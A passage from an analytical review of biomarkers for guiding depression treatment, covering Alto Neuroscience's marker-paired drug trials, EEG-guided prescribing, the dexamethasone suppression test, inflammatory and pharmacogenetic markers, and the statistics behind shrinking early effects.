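Alto Neuroscience, the company founded by SELSER co-developer Amit Etkin, tries to pair each of its drugs with a marker. ALTO-100 is a pill intended to increase plasticity in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. Its marker is a verbal memory test rather than a brain recording. Patients recall lists of unrelated words online, by themselves, in under 20 minutes, according to the company's description quoted in Psychiatric Times' *Disappointing Phase 2b Results for ALTO-100 for MDD, Precision Medicine* (2024). Alto reasoned that poor verbal memory reflects weak hippocampal plasticity, so people who score poorly on the test should benefit most from the drug.

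The early results looked good. According to BioSpace's *Alto’s Neuropsychiatric Platform Scores Third Mid-Stage Win*, 61% of marker-positive patients responded in the phase 2a trial, compared with 33% of the others. After six weeks, MADRS scores had fallen by an average of 15.5 points in the marker-positive group and 10.6 points in the others.

But phase 2a had no placebo arm. The registry entry, *ALTO-100 in MDD and/or PTSD* (2021), lists a single group of 245 people with depression, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) or both, all of whom knew they were taking the drug. Alto Neuroscience described the trial as "holdout dataset-controlled", which means that the analysts set aside some of the patients' data to test the marker, not that some patients took a placebo.

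Alto Neuroscience's *Identification and Prospective Replication of a Cognitive Biomarker* (2024) describes the analysis, which covered 123 people with moderate to severe depression. Analysts developed the marker on 30 of them and could not see the data from the other 93 until they had chosen it. Among those 93, the 42 patients with poor memory improved by up to about 0.6 standard deviations more than the 51 with good memory. The 61% and 33% response rates probably come from all 123 patients, including the 30 used to develop the marker, because the poster plots response rates for that group.

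Holding back three-quarters of the patients gave better protection against overfitting than most EEG and imaging studies had. But there was no placebo group, so the gap between 61% and 33% could still be purely prognostic.

Alto had reason to doubt that the marker was merely prognostic. Earlier research had linked poor cognition to worse outcomes in depression, so patients with poor memory would have been expected to improve less than the others. This makes the result more interesting, but expectations from other studies are a weak substitute for a placebo group. The evidence was also weaker in PTSD, where 46% of marker-positive patients responded, compared with 26% of the others (p = 0.065).

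### The placebo-controlled trial

The phase 2b trial added the missing comparison with placebo. Investigators at 34 US sites gave 301 adults with depression the memory test, then randomly assigned them to six weeks of ALTO-100 or placebo. In October 2024, Alto Neuroscience announced that the trial had missed its primary endpoint, because marker-positive patients on the drug had not improved significantly more on the MADRS than those on placebo. The drug also failed to beat placebo in the key secondary analyses.

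Alto Neuroscience (2025) later reported that the main analysis included 196 marker-positive patients. The trial also included marker-negative patients, so it was stratified, but its primary endpoint concerned only the marker-positive group.

Neither announcement gives the size of the difference between drug and placebo. If the 196 patients were split evenly, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.14 standard deviations, and the drug would have needed an observed advantage of about 0.28 to reach statistical significance. With a true benefit of 0.3, similar to that of sertraline in EMBARC, the trial would have reached significance only slightly more than half the time. With a true benefit of 0.5, it would have done so about 94% of the time. The trial is therefore strong evidence against the large benefit that a good marker was supposed to reveal, but weak evidence against an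 ordinary antidepressant effect.

### Was it the drug, the marker or the trial?

Each explanation for the failure predicts a different pattern of results.

| Explanation | Benefit over placebo, marker-positive | Benefit over placebo, marker-negative | If everyone had taken their pills |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug does not work | None | None | Still none |
| The drug works, but the marker does not select | Some | About the same | Similar benefit in both groups |
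| The drug and marker work, but the trial was poorly run | Small | Smaller or none | Clear benefit in the marker-positive group |

A useless marker could explain the result only if ALTO-100 helps a minority of patients and the memory test failed to find them. If the drug helped most people with depression, it would have helped the marker-positive patients too, even if the memory test were arbitrary. If the drug helps nobody, the trial did not test the marker, because there was no benefit to predict.

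Alto's managers initially said that the trial was well conducted and that the placebo response was within historical norms, according to analysts at the investment bank William Blair cited in Fierce Biotech's *Alto's midphase depression trial falls flat*. A high placebo response is a common explanation for failed antidepressant trials. Fierce Biotech inferred that the drug, rather than the trial, had caused the failure.

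Alto offered another explanation after a fuller analysis. Of the marker-positive patients, 61 had taken ALTO-100 or placebo in addition to their existing antidepressant. In this subgroup, the drug beat placebo by 0.47 standard deviations (p = 0.09). Alto had planned this analysis in advance, but the subgroup was too small to make a significant result likely. Compliance with the study medication was 100% in patients who also took another antidepressant and 56% in those who did not.

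Missed doses on that scale would weaken a drug's apparent effect. Suppose ALTO-100 has a true benefit of 0.47 standard deviations in anyone who takes it, and that 56% of the other 135 marker-positive patients took it while the rest took none. The average benefit would be about 0.26 among those 135 and about 0.33 across all 196. A trial of this size would detect an effect of 0.33 a little under two-thirds of the time. Poor compliance could therefore have hidden a real effect, but the 0.47 is a subgroup estimate with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to almost one standard deviation.

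Alto's other argument comes from blood tests. Among patients whose blood contained ALTO-100, those with the marker improved more than patients on placebo and more than marker-negative patients. The comparison with placebo is not randomised, though. Patients who take their pills reliably may differ from those who don't in ways that affect recovery, and a test for ALTO-100 cannot identify the equally reliable patients on placebo. The company did not report the size of the subset or of the difference.

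The simplest explanation is that ALTO-100 has little or no antidepressant effect, since the main evidence for such an effect came from a trial without a placebo group. The missed doses leave some room for doubt. Alto is now testing the drug in about 200 patients with bipolar depression, with $11.7 million from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity. Patients in this trial take ALTO-100 alongside other treatment, and the company previously reported full compliance among patients who took it that way. If the drug fails again under those conditions, poor compliance will be a much less convincing explanation for the first failure. Alto originally expected the result in the second half of 2026 but now expects it in mid-2027 (Alto Neuroscience, 2026).

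### ALTO-300 and the single-electrode EEG

ALTO-300 is agomelatine, which regulators in Europe and Australia have approved as an antidepressant. Alto is developing it in the United States as an addition to an antidepressant that has not worked well enough. The marker is sample entropy, a measure of how irregular the resting EEG signal is. Alto Neuroscience (2024) states that it can be calculated from a single electrode. About half of people with depression have the marker.

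The early evidence for ALTO-300 resembled that for ALTO-100. In a phase 2a trial of 239 patients, Alto recorded EEGs from 110 and compared those with and without the marker. BioSpace reported that after a week on the drug, MADRS scores had fallen by 8.3 points in patients with the marker and 5.7 points in those without it (p = 0.03). Both groups were taking ALTO-300, so the marker could again be prognostic.

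Alto has also looked for a biological link between entropy and agomelatine, which blocks a serotonin receptor called 5-HT2C. When 13 mice were given a drug that activates this receptor, their sample entropy rose with the dose. Patients with high entropy might therefore have an overactive 5-HT2C system, which agomelatine would calm. This is a plausible rationale for the marker, but many things can make an EEG irregular, and the mouse experiment did not test whether entropy predicts recovery.

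The phase 2b trial randomly assigns patients to six weeks of ALTO-300 or placebo, and its primary outcome is the change in MADRS score in patients with the marker. After ALTO-100 failed, Alto Neuroscience reviewed its other trials and added an interim analysis to this one. A committee first excluded some sites and patients, which left 87 marker-positive patients. The analysis led to a recommendation to continue the trial and add about 50 marker-positive patients, for a final total of about 200. Alto Neuroscience (2025) called this outcome favourable but did not report an effect size.

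The committee did not know who was taking the drug, so its exclusions should not have favoured ALTO-300 over placebo. The exclusions do change whom the result applies to, because an ordinary clinic will not have a committee to remove unsuitable patients. A recommendation to enlarge a trial is only mildly encouraging, because it usually means that the drug has not clearly failed but the original number of patients might be too small.

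In December 2024, Alto expected final results in the first half of 2025. After the interim analysis, it moved the date to mid-2026, and in its report for the third quarter of 2026 it expected them in the first half of 2027. The trial is still enrolling, and there is no result yet on whether the drug beats placebo in marker-positive patients.

Etkin told Psychiatric Times (2024) that he expects agomelatine's label to include the EEG marker, so psychiatrists would have to measure it. To justify this requirement, Alto would need to show that marker-negative patients benefit less from the drug, not only that it beats placebo in marker-positive patients. Agomelatine is already sold elsewhere without EEG selection, so it may well help marker-negative patients just as much.

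### Alto's other trials

Alto's other recent trials have not produced a validated selection marker either. The company tested ALTO-203 in 69 people with depression and marked anhedonia, selecting patients by a symptom. Psychiatric Times reported that the drug missed its primary endpoint, an improvement in positive emotion after a single dose. After four weeks of daily treatment, its advantage over placebo on the MADRS was 0.9 points.

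Alto then pointed to the ratio of theta to beta power in the EEG. Attention improved most in patients whose ratio was more abnormal at the start. The company regards this as a replication of an earlier study in healthy people, and it may help to find a use for the drug in disorders of attention or sleepiness. But the trial set out to change a different outcome, and this result does not show that the ratio predicts recovery from depression.

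The trial of ALTO-101, a drug for cognitive problems in schizophrenia, used EEG to measure the drug's effect rather than to choose patients. The main measure was theta-ITC, which reflects how consistently theta waves line up when a stimulus is repeated. Among 83 patients, the drug's advantage was 0.34 standard deviations, just short of significance (p = 0.052). In a planned analysis of 59 patients with worse cognition, it was 0.44 (p = 0.03). Alto Neuroscience does not plan to continue developing ALTO-101 for this use on its own.

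Alto Neuroscience's leading drug is now ALTO-207, which combines pramipexole, a drug that acts on dopamine receptors, with an anti-nausea drug. The company says its phase 2b trial will select about 178 patients by their treatment history. They must have had two to five failed treatments in their current episode, which a doctor can find out by asking.

EEG can also be useful without a moderator. Alto Neuroscience (2026) reports an EEG marker that predicts improvement on placebo and on various treatments. When the company adjusted for the marker in two completed trials, the estimated drug effects became larger. Adjusting for a prognostic marker can make a trial's estimates more precise because the marker explains some of the variation between patients. If it explains 20% of that variation, precision improves as much as it would from enrolling 25% more patients. This may be a more realistic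 use for many EEG markers than choosing treatments. But adjustment should mainly narrow the uncertainty around an effect, not increase the estimate, so the larger estimates need confirmation in trials that specify the adjustment in advance.

### A genetic marker for BH-200

HMNC Brain Health, another company developing drugs for depression, chose not to use its marker to select patients or treatment during the trial. Its drug BH-200, acquired from Sanofi, blocks a receptor for vasopressin, a hormone involved in the stress response. HMNC paired the drug with a test of genes related to vasopressin signalling.

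Hans Eriksson, HMNC's chief medical officer, told Kartal-Allen in an interview that a company can either measure a marker before a trial and use it to assign patients, or take samples before the trial and analyse the marker afterwards. HMNC analysed its marker afterwards because regulators are reluctant to let companies assign treatment using an unvalidated marker. During the trial, nobody knew which patients had the favourable genetic profile.

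Researchers can analyse samples later and still estimate b3 if the trial has a placebo group and they fix the genetic test before they see any outcomes. They do this by comparing the drug's benefit in marker-positive and marker-negative patients. If they can still adjust the test, they risk fitting it to the results. Eriksson said that the test seems able to identify people who do better on the drug, but he gave no figures.

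He also described a practical obstacle. It takes about three weeks to find out from the blood test whether a patient is a suitable candidate. By then, a psychiatrist who had started an ordinary antidepressant on the day of the test would already have some indication of whether it worked.

### Prescribing from an EEG report

Unlike the markers in the EEG section, the PEER system (Psychiatric Encephalography Evaluation Registry), earlier called referenced EEG, recommends drugs by comparing a patient's EEG with a database of about 11,000 recordings and 39,000 treatment outcomes. The software looks for abnormalities in the patient's EEG, then identifies drugs that helped people with similar abnormalities, whatever their diagnosis. The doctor receives a report covering many drugs and can also use it to choose a combination.

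Schiller reviews four randomised trials. All of them favoured PEER, but they did not all compare the groups that the researchers had randomised.

| Trial | Patients | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pilot | 13 | EEG-guided or usual care | Larger falls in depression scores with guidance (p < 0.009) |
| Second pilot | 18 completed | Treatment consistent with the EEG report (12) or not (6) | Better mood and quality of life when consistent |
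| Multicentre trial | 114 randomised, 82 completed | EEG-guided care or a modified STAR\*D sequence | Symptom score fell by 6.8 points with guidance, 4.5 without |
| Two military hospitals | 150 enrolled | Doctor followed the report or did not | Symptom score fell by 30% if followed, 12% if not (39 patients) |

In the second pilot and the military trial, the researchers grouped patients by whether their treatment agreed with the report. This gives up the main advantage of randomisation. Doctors may ignore a recommendation because the patient has already tried the drug, has another illness or is too unwell to risk a change. Such patients might do worse even if the report were worthless. In the military trial, the researchers chose this comparison after the fact, and Schiller gives no result for the groups as randomised.

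The multicentre trial is the best evidence for PEER. Its figures of 6.8 and 4.5 points come from an analysis limited to patients who followed the protocol. An analysis that included more of the randomised patients gave 5.7 and 4.2, which reduced the advantage from 2.3 points to 1.5 but left it statistically significant. Patients filled in the questionnaire themselves and the trial was only single-blind, so expectations could have affected the scores. Guided patients may also have received different kinds of drugs or more combinations. A useful control would give some doctors a convincing report based on another patient's EEG. If their patients did equally well, matching the drug to the patient's own EEG would not be the cause of the benefit.

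Schiller does not say who funded the trials. He was affiliated with MYnd Analytics, which sells PEER, and co-authored the second pilot. His 2019 review includes a statement declaring no commercial or financial conflicts.

A Dutch group tried a simpler rule, based on published EEG findings from iSPOT-D and related work. One finding was that alpha asymmetry was linked to SSRI response in women. Another was that patients with unusual EEG patterns, such as brief sharp waves of the kind seen in epilepsy, were less likely to respond to escitalopram or venlafaxine but did as well as other patients on sertraline. In *EEG biomarkers in depression*, van der Vinne (2020) described using an EEG-based rule to choose patients' antidepressants as the next step. She noted that researchers had rarely, if ever, tested the most promising EEG markers prospectively.

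The group did this work at a Dutch mental health clinic and the research institute Brainclinics, and described the trial as a feasibility study, which mainly shows whether clinics can record an EEG, interpret it and get a recommendation to the doctor in time. The unusual patterns can affect only a few decisions, because only 3% to 5% of people with depression have them. Even if sertraline were much better for these patients, the average result across a clinic would hardly change.

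### Connectivity-guided stimulation

The BRIGhTMIND trial (Morriss and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2024) tested whether magnetic stimulation works better when clinicians use resting fMRI to decide where to aim it. The trial randomised 255 people with treatment-resistant depression at five centres. For 128 of them, clinicians used the fMRI scan to target a spot in the left prefrontal cortex chosen for its connection with the right insula. The other 127 received stimulation at the standard prefrontal site, which clinicians located with a structural MRI scan.

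Both groups improved, and the improvement lasted for 26 weeks. They differed by 0.31 points on the HAM-D, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.87 points in favour of connectivity guidance to 1.24 in favour of the standard site. Unlike the ALTO-100 result, this one is precise enough to rule out an average advantage of two points or more.

The two groups also received different patterns of magnetic pulses. The guided group received theta burst stimulation, which uses short bursts, and the standard group received conventional repetitive stimulation. A less effective pulse pattern could therefore have cancelled out a benefit from better targeting, although other trials have found the two patterns about equally effective. BRIGhTMIND also used a different connection from the subgenual one in Fox's work, so it did not directly test that target. It does show that a personalised scan can fail to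 measurably improve a treatment that already works fairly well without one.

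## Which markers reached the clinic, and what kept the others out?

Some laboratory tests are already part of depression care. The *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update* mentions a blood count and a thyroid test, which are cheap and can rule out anaemia and thyroid disease, other illnesses that can cause low mood and be treated. Tests meant to help choose an antidepressant have done much worse. Psychiatrists took up a hormone test in the early 1980s and dropped it within a decade. Inflammatory markers in the blood correlate with response, but too weakly to guide treatment. Companies now sell genetic tests, but these mostly concern how fast the body breaks down a drug.

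### From association to clinical test

A useful test needs three properties. Analytic validity means the measurement is dependable, so two laboratories get the same result from the same sample. Clinical validity means the result predicts the outcome in the kind of patient who will take the test. Clinical utility means patients do better when their doctors use the test.

Abi-Dargham and colleagues divide the work into four stages in their 2023 review of psychiatric biomarkers.

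| Stage | What researchers need to show | Example of a difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | The result could change a decision | Nobody has tested what high blood serotonin predicts in autism |
| Internal validation | The marker reflects the process of interest and not something else | Obesity and smoking also raise inflammatory markers |
| External validation | The marker predicts well in an independent sample | The ATR index predicted remission poorly in a later trial |
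| Clinical utility | The marker improves on existing information at a reasonable cost | Genetic tests have produced only small gains |

They say that most candidates never get past internal validation. They cite an AUC above 0.8 as a rough minimum for external validation, but would accept less where a wrong prediction could be catastrophic, as in suicide prevention.

Blood serotonin in autism shows how a marker can stall at the first stage. Researchers reported high levels in 1961, and a meta-analysis later found them in more than a quarter of autistic people. But after six decades, no prospective study had tested whether the marker predicts autism in infants or response to drugs that act on serotonin. In their review, Abi-Dargham and colleagues blame the usual study design, which compares people who have been ill for years with healthy volunteers, two groups that doctors rarely need a test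 to tell apart. They recommend designing each study around one clinical decision from the start, much as companies develop a drug for a particular use.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can also "qualify" a biomarker for a stated use in drug development. Any company can then rely on the marker for that purpose in its trials without justifying it again. Qualification doesn't authorise anyone to sell the test to clinics, and it doesn't show that patients benefit from using the test.

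### The dexamethasone suppression test

Dexamethasone is a synthetic hormone that normally makes the body produce less cortisol, a stress hormone. In the dexamethasone suppression test (DST), the patient swallows 1 mg late in the evening and gives blood the next afternoon and night. If either sample contains more than 5 micrograms of cortisol per decilitre, the test is positive and the patient is called a "nonsuppressor". Endocrinologists introduced the test in 1960 to diagnose Cushing's syndrome, a disorder of excess cortisol.

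In *A Specific Laboratory Test for the Diagnosis of Melancholia* (1981), Bernard Carroll, Michael Feinberg and colleagues proposed using the dexamethasone suppression test (DST) to diagnose melancholia, a severe form of depression that often has no obvious trigger and involves marked slowing or agitation. Among the 438 people they studied, almost all abnormal results were in patients with melancholia. In *Cortisol and the Dexamethasone Suppression Test as a Biomarker for Melancholic Depression*, Schumacher and Santambrogio (2023) give the test's sensitivity as 67% in inpatients and 49% in outpatients, with a specificity of 96%.

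This claim about diagnosis also had consequences for treatment. Lutz explains in *The Rise and Fall of the Dexamethasone Suppression Test* that the test would ideally have helped doctors identify the patients most likely to respond to tricyclic antidepressants, an older class of drugs, or to electroconvulsive therapy.

Others hoped that doctors could use the DST to choose between antidepressants. Pollock and Sheehan (1982), in *Objectifying Psychiatric Diagnosis and Treatment with the Dexamethasone Suppression Test*, told family doctors that nonsuppressors probably lacked noradrenaline and should respond best to drugs that act on it. In one preliminary study, nonsuppressors had improved on desipramine or imipramine but not on amitriptyline or clomipramine, and patients with normal results had shown the opposite pattern. The DST would have been a very useful moderator if this were true, but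 Carroll had found no such pattern. Pollock and Sheehan called the literature on this question "shallow and murky", but still concluded that the test had the potential to revolutionise treatment.

### What did the DST predict about treatment?

Later studies found that a DST before treatment was a poor predictor of who would improve. The study *Does the Dexamethasone Suppression Test Predict Antidepressant Treatment Success?* found no significant difference in improvement between patients with normal and abnormal results. *Prognostic validity of the dexamethasone suppression test* followed 165 inpatients for six months and found that the first test did not predict any of the outcomes measured. A 1993 meta-analysis of 144 articles, *The DST as a predictor of outcome in depression*, also found that the initial result did not predict response to antidepressants.

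By then, an American Psychiatric Association task force had reached a similar conclusion. Its 1987 report, *The dexamethasone suppression test*, said that a positive result did not significantly raise the likelihood of response and that a negative one was no reason to withhold an antidepressant.

The task force left open the possibility that nonsuppressors were less likely to improve on placebo, as some data suggested. Most of these studies could not have detected this. Suppose that 60% of patients respond to a drug whatever their DST result, but that on placebo 20% of nonsuppressors respond and 40% of the others do. The drug then adds 40 percentage points for nonsuppressors and 20 for everyone else. In the first section's equation, b2 is −20 and b3 is +20. These cancel out in any study where everyone takes the drug, so the DST would look useless there even though it was a moderator.

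The evidence for this is mixed. *Value of the DST for predicting response of patients with major depression*, a 1990 study, compared patients during a week in hospital without antidepressants. Nonsuppressors were about as likely to improve as the others, contrary to the earlier placebo studies. But one week without antidepressants is a poor substitute for a full course of placebo, so the result doesn't settle the matter.

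Repeating the test during treatment seemed more informative. The task force reported that patients who seemed recovered but still had abnormal results might be at higher risk of relapse or suicidal behaviour. Even so, hormone results can change independently of mood. *The Combined Dexamethasone/CRH Test (DEX/CRH Test) and Prediction of Acute Treatment Response* (Schüle, Baghai and colleagues, 2009) examined a later version of the test in 114 inpatients. Nonsuppression at admission was unrelated to response, and in 39.5% of patients the stress-hormone system was more active at discharge, although they had improved clinically.

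### Why the first accuracy figures did not hold

The measurement was unreliable. Schumacher and Santambrogio describe a comparison of 16 commercial cortisol kits in which samples containing 5 micrograms per decilitre, the cutoff, gave readings from 4.3 to 8.7. The same patient could be negative at one hospital and clearly positive at another. Cortisol also enters the blood in pulses that can be larger than the cutoff, so the result depends partly on when a nurse draws the sample. In one group of 65 patients, 31% were positive when researchers used the standard two samples and 44% when they used six.

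People also break down dexamethasone at very different rates. Jay Amsterdam, an early DST researcher whom Lutz interviewed, put the variation at 30-fold. A patient who clears the drug quickly may have high cortisol the next day simply because little dexamethasone is left. Laboratories could have measured dexamethasone as well as cortisol, but Amsterdam said this raised the price beyond what insurers would pay.

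These problems show up in an international study that the World Health Organization published in 1987. Across 13 centres, the share of depressed patients who tested positive ranged from 15% to 71%, and the share of healthy volunteers who tested positive ranged from 0% to 40%.

Accuracy also fell when the comparison became more realistic. The DST separates people with melancholia from healthy volunteers fairly well, but a psychiatrist needs to separate melancholia from other kinds of depression. A 1987 review by Helmfried Klein pooled ten studies that made this comparison and found positive tests in 43% of patients with melancholia and 24% of those with other depressions. If half of a clinic's depressed patients have melancholia, a positive result would be correct 94% of the time based on Carroll's inpatient figures, but 64% of the time based on Klein's.

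Schumacher and Santambrogio think psychiatry gave up on the dexamethasone suppression test (DST) too soon. Most later researchers used broader definitions of melancholia than Carroll had, and many changed the dose or the timing. The statistician Helena Kraemer complained that there were "almost as many DSTs as there are DST studies". In research that graded melancholia by visible signs such as slowed movement, the share of positive tests rose steadily from 30% in patients with the fewest signs to 90% in those with the most. So the test probably detects something about severe depression.

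But differences in procedure cannot fully explain why Klein found higher rates than the 4% Carroll had reported. Across all the studies Klein looked at, 24% of psychiatric patients without depression tested positive. In the studies that had used Carroll's dose, timing and cutoff, 31% did.

### Inflammatory markers

The liver releases C-reactive protein (CRP) during inflammation. Hospitals measure it routinely and cheaply, so a CRP test would avoid many of the practical problems of EEG or brain imaging.

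*The Role of Inflammatory Markers as Predictors of Response to Antidepressants* (Hummad, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) pooled 17 studies of CRP and related molecules. Patients with high levels before treatment had about twice the odds of not responding (odds ratio 2.11, 95% confidence interval 1.84 to 2.43). The odds ratio for CRP alone was 2.47.

An odds ratio of 2.11 is less impressive than it may sound. If half of the patients with normal levels fail to respond, about 68% of those with high levels will also fail to respond. The remaining 32% would lose an effective treatment if doctors withheld the drug because of the blood test. The EEG markers in the 2019 meta-analysis had a pooled odds ratio about three times as high and still fell short of clinical use.

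The pooled figure is also less certain than reported. Hummad and colleagues give a total of 1,535 participants, but the sample sizes in their table add up to 1,635. Even if 1,535 people were split as favourably as possible between high and low levels, and between responders and non-responders, the interval would be about 1.7 to 2.6, which is wider than the one they report. They did not register their protocol, and one of the included trials tested infliximab, an anti-inflammatory drug, rather than an antidepressant. The direction of the association may well be right, since CANMAT also describes it as consistent, but its exact size deserves little weight.

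These results also do not show that inflammation stops antidepressants from working. Obesity, smoking and physical illness raise CRP and could make depression harder to treat for other reasons, and many of the studies did not adjust for them. The studies also used different thresholds for high CRP, from 1 to 10 mg per litre, so a patient could count as inflamed in one study and normal in another.

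A few trials come closer to finding a moderator. In GENDEP, which compared the SSRI escitalopram with the older drug nortriptyline, patients with CRP of at least 1 mg per litre did better on nortriptyline. In the placebo-controlled infliximab trial of 60 patients, those with high CRP were more likely to respond to the drug. Either result could eventually help a doctor choose a treatment. But Hummad and colleagues found no trial that compared using an inflammatory marker to choose treatment with ordinary care, and they conclude that the evidence does not support routine use of these markers.

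### Pharmacogenetic tests

Pharmacogenetic tests look for gene variants that affect how a person reacts to a drug. Most genes in the commercial tests for antidepressants code for liver enzymes, such as CYP2D6 and CYP2C19, that break the drugs down. People with a slow version of an enzyme build up more of the drug at a given dose and may have more side effects, while people with a fast version may have too little in their blood for the drug to work. Some companies add genes for the serotonin transporter and serotonin receptors, which relate more directly to the drug's action in the brain.

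A test of liver enzymes therefore mainly helps in choosing a dose. It can predict whether a drug will help only if the drug's blood levels predict that, and CANMAT describes the relationship between antidepressant levels and outcomes as weak. A patient with ordinary enzymes can still fail to improve on any of the drugs the test report recommends.

The meta-analyses that CANMAT reviewed found response rates 4.6 to 7.2 percentage points higher with testing than with usual care, so doctors would have to test 14 to 22 patients to get one more response. Lack of blinding could account for some of the gain, because patients who believe their drug matches their genes may expect to do better.

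PRIME Care, a large US trial published in *JAMA* in 2022, tested whether patients do better when their doctors have the genetic results. Oslin and colleagues randomised 1,944 veterans with depression into two groups. Clinicians received the results straight away in one group and after 24 weeks in the other.

The test results changed prescribing. About 59% of patients in the guided group received a drug with no predicted gene interaction, compared with 26% in the usual-care group. The effect on depression was much smaller. Over the 24 weeks, remission was 2.8 percentage points more common with testing (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 5.1), or about one extra patient in remission for every 36 tested. At week 24 itself, the difference was 1.5 points and no longer statistically significant.

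This is partly because few patients had much to gain from testing. Only about 20% of those in usual care received a drug with a substantial predicted interaction, and testing reduced this to about 11%. Most of the others would have received a reasonably suitable drug without testing. Their inclusion dilutes the average benefit, so strategy trials need many patients.

US regulators treat dose and benefit as separate questions. In 2018, the FDA warned against genetic tests that claimed to predict which antidepressant would work, and said that nobody had established a link between gene variants and the drugs' effectiveness. But it accepts that some variants affect drug levels. The US label for citalopram, for example, limits the dose to 20 mg a day for people with very low CYP2C19 activity.

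Laboratories have been able to sell many tests they develop themselves without FDA review. The agency issued a rule in 2024 to regulate these tests more closely, but a federal court in Texas struck it down in March 2025.

CANMAT advises against routine pharmacogenetic testing because the benefits are too small and inconsistent to justify delaying treatment to wait for results. It does see a use for testing when a patient has severe side effects on a low dose or no improvement on a full one. Unusual metabolism is a plausible explanation for either problem, and the doctor could use the result to decide what to change.

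### Why CANMAT does not recommend EEG or blood markers

CANMAT rejects CRP and other blood markers as routine tests because their effects are too small. It rejects routine EEG testing because the evidence is at an early stage, the effects are modest, the test needs special equipment, and nobody has shown that patients with an unfavourable result do better on another treatment.

The last reason is the most important, and neither cheaper equipment nor larger studies of a single drug would remove it. An unfavourable EEG is useful only for prognosis unless another treatment offers the patient better odds.

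Comai, Manchia and colleagues published a more recent review, *Moving toward precision and personalized treatment strategies in psychiatry* (2025), from a precision-psychiatry network of the CINP, an international association for research on psychiatric drugs. They are more hopeful than CANMAT, but they say that imaging markers able to predict an individual's outcome remain scarce and that protein markers are still far from clinical use. They also doubt that psychiatry will ever match the diagnostic accuracy of cancer medicine. Their review is a broad narrative survey, and they are generous to some EEG markers. For instance, they describe frontal alpha asymmetry as seemingly well established without mentioning the negative overall result in iSPOT-D.

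### Did selling tests early harm the field?

Several researchers think it did. Feinberg told Lutz that Carroll had begun to oversell the DST, and Amsterdam recalled private hospitals selling "the depression test" indiscriminately to wealthy patients. In their 2023 review, Abi-Dargham and colleagues call a blood test for autism a cautionary tale. Its developers reported 53% sensitivity and 91% specificity, and the test went on sale without evidence that it improved screening or diagnosis. About 2% of school-aged children have an autism diagnosis, so if parents used the test on children in general, about one positive result in nine would be correct.

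Selling a test early can mislead the people who buy it. Once a company has customers, it has less reason to pay for a trial that might show its test doesn't work. Disappointed doctors may also become suspicious of the next marker, even if it is better.

But the DST's history is weak evidence that sales were the main problem. Amsterdam's account of the hospitals is one man's recollection, and the test would have failed to predict drug response whether or not anybody sold it. Lutz puts more weight on the failure to standardise it. Feinberg told her that somebody needed to do the tedious work of sorting out assays and procedures, but that nobody was willing. He thought the DST might have become a standard test if drug companies had used it in their trials. Alto's programme resembles what he had in mind, but ALTO-100 failed, so company backing doesn't guarantee a usable marker.

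### Do markers face a higher standard than clinical judgement?

Researchers judged the DST by how well it agreed with psychiatrists' diagnoses of melancholia, so a correct result would have counted as an error whenever the psychiatrist was wrong. Psychiatrists also disagreed about what melancholia was. Mark Zimmerman, who compared four definitions of it, asked how anyone could validate a biological marker of a condition that had no valid clinical definition.

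Guideline writers also accept ordinary practice on fairly weak evidence. CANMAT says its principles for assessing and managing depression rest mostly on weaker forms of evidence, such as expert consensus. Psychiatrists often match drugs to symptoms, for example by giving a sedating antidepressant to an anxious patient who cannot sleep. Comai and colleagues found very few studies of whether such matching improves outcomes. If a company proposed this kind of matching as a new commercial test, a guideline panel would probably reject it.

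Some of this difference is justified. A doctor has to choose a drug somehow, and asking about sleep costs almost nothing and causes no delay. A laboratory test takes money and time that the clinic could spend on something else, such as an earlier follow-up appointment. People may also trust a laboratory number more than they should, which is presumably why the American Psychiatric Association's task force said that a negative DST was no reason to withhold treatment.

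The objection is strongest when guideline writers require a marker to be highly accurate without asking how accurate doctors are. A strategy trial avoids this problem because it compares the marker with ordinary prescribing. In PRIME Care, the genetic test only had to improve on the usual choices of the veterans' own clinicians, and it did so by less than three percentage points.

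## Why did strong early results shrink?

Most of the markers described so far looked better in the first study to report them than in later studies. Patients, drugs and equipment differed between studies, which may explain part of the decline. But a marker's apparent accuracy would probably have fallen for statistical reasons even if every study had used the same clinic and the same kind of patient. Short calculations give a rough idea of the size of these statistical effects.

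### Testing many features

At the 5% significance level, a worthless feature will appear to predict response one time in 20. Suppose a researcher tests 20 independent features, none of which has anything to do with response. The chance that all 20 correctly come out negative is 0.95^20, or 36%, so the chance of at least one false finding is:

1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64

If a study runs independent tests on 100 features unrelated to improvement, each at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false finding is over 99%. These findings need not look weak, since in a sample of 50 patients the best of 20 such features would typically correlate with improvement at about 0.3.

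Real EEG and imaging features overlap, which lowers the 64% somewhat, but researchers' choices can also act as extra tests. The studies reviewed in *Predicting treatment response using EEG in major depressive disorder* defined response as a 40%, 45% or 50% fall in symptoms, and measured it anywhere from four hours to 12 weeks after treatment began. A researcher who chooses one of these definitions after seeing the data has in effect run several tests, even if only one appears in the paper. The same review mentions an experiment in which 70 teams received the same fMRI data set and hypotheses, and came to notably different conclusions.

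The simplest correction is to divide the significance level by the number of tests. For 20 features, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.0025, which returns the overall chance of a false finding to about 5%. This works only if the researcher counts every test, and it makes real effects harder to detect.

### Why small studies overstate real effects

Suppose a marker does predict improvement, but only modestly, with a true correlation of 0.2. It then explains 4% of the variation in improvement between patients. In a study of 40 patients, a correlation has to be at least 0.31 to reach significance, so any significant positive result would overstate the true correlation by more than half.

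| Patients | Smallest significant correlation | Chance of reaching it | Average correlation in significant studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.31 | 24% | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 52% | 0.27 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 98% | 0.20 |

If journals publish mainly significant results, the published studies of 40 patients will report about twice the true correlation and nearly four times the true share of variation explained. A later study of 400 patients will then find the true correlation of 0.20, and the marker will seem to have failed even though only the first estimate was wrong. Correcting for 20 tests makes the exaggeration worse, because a study of 40 patients then needs a correlation of about 0.46 to reach significance. Widge and colleagues found signs of selective publication in the EEG research.

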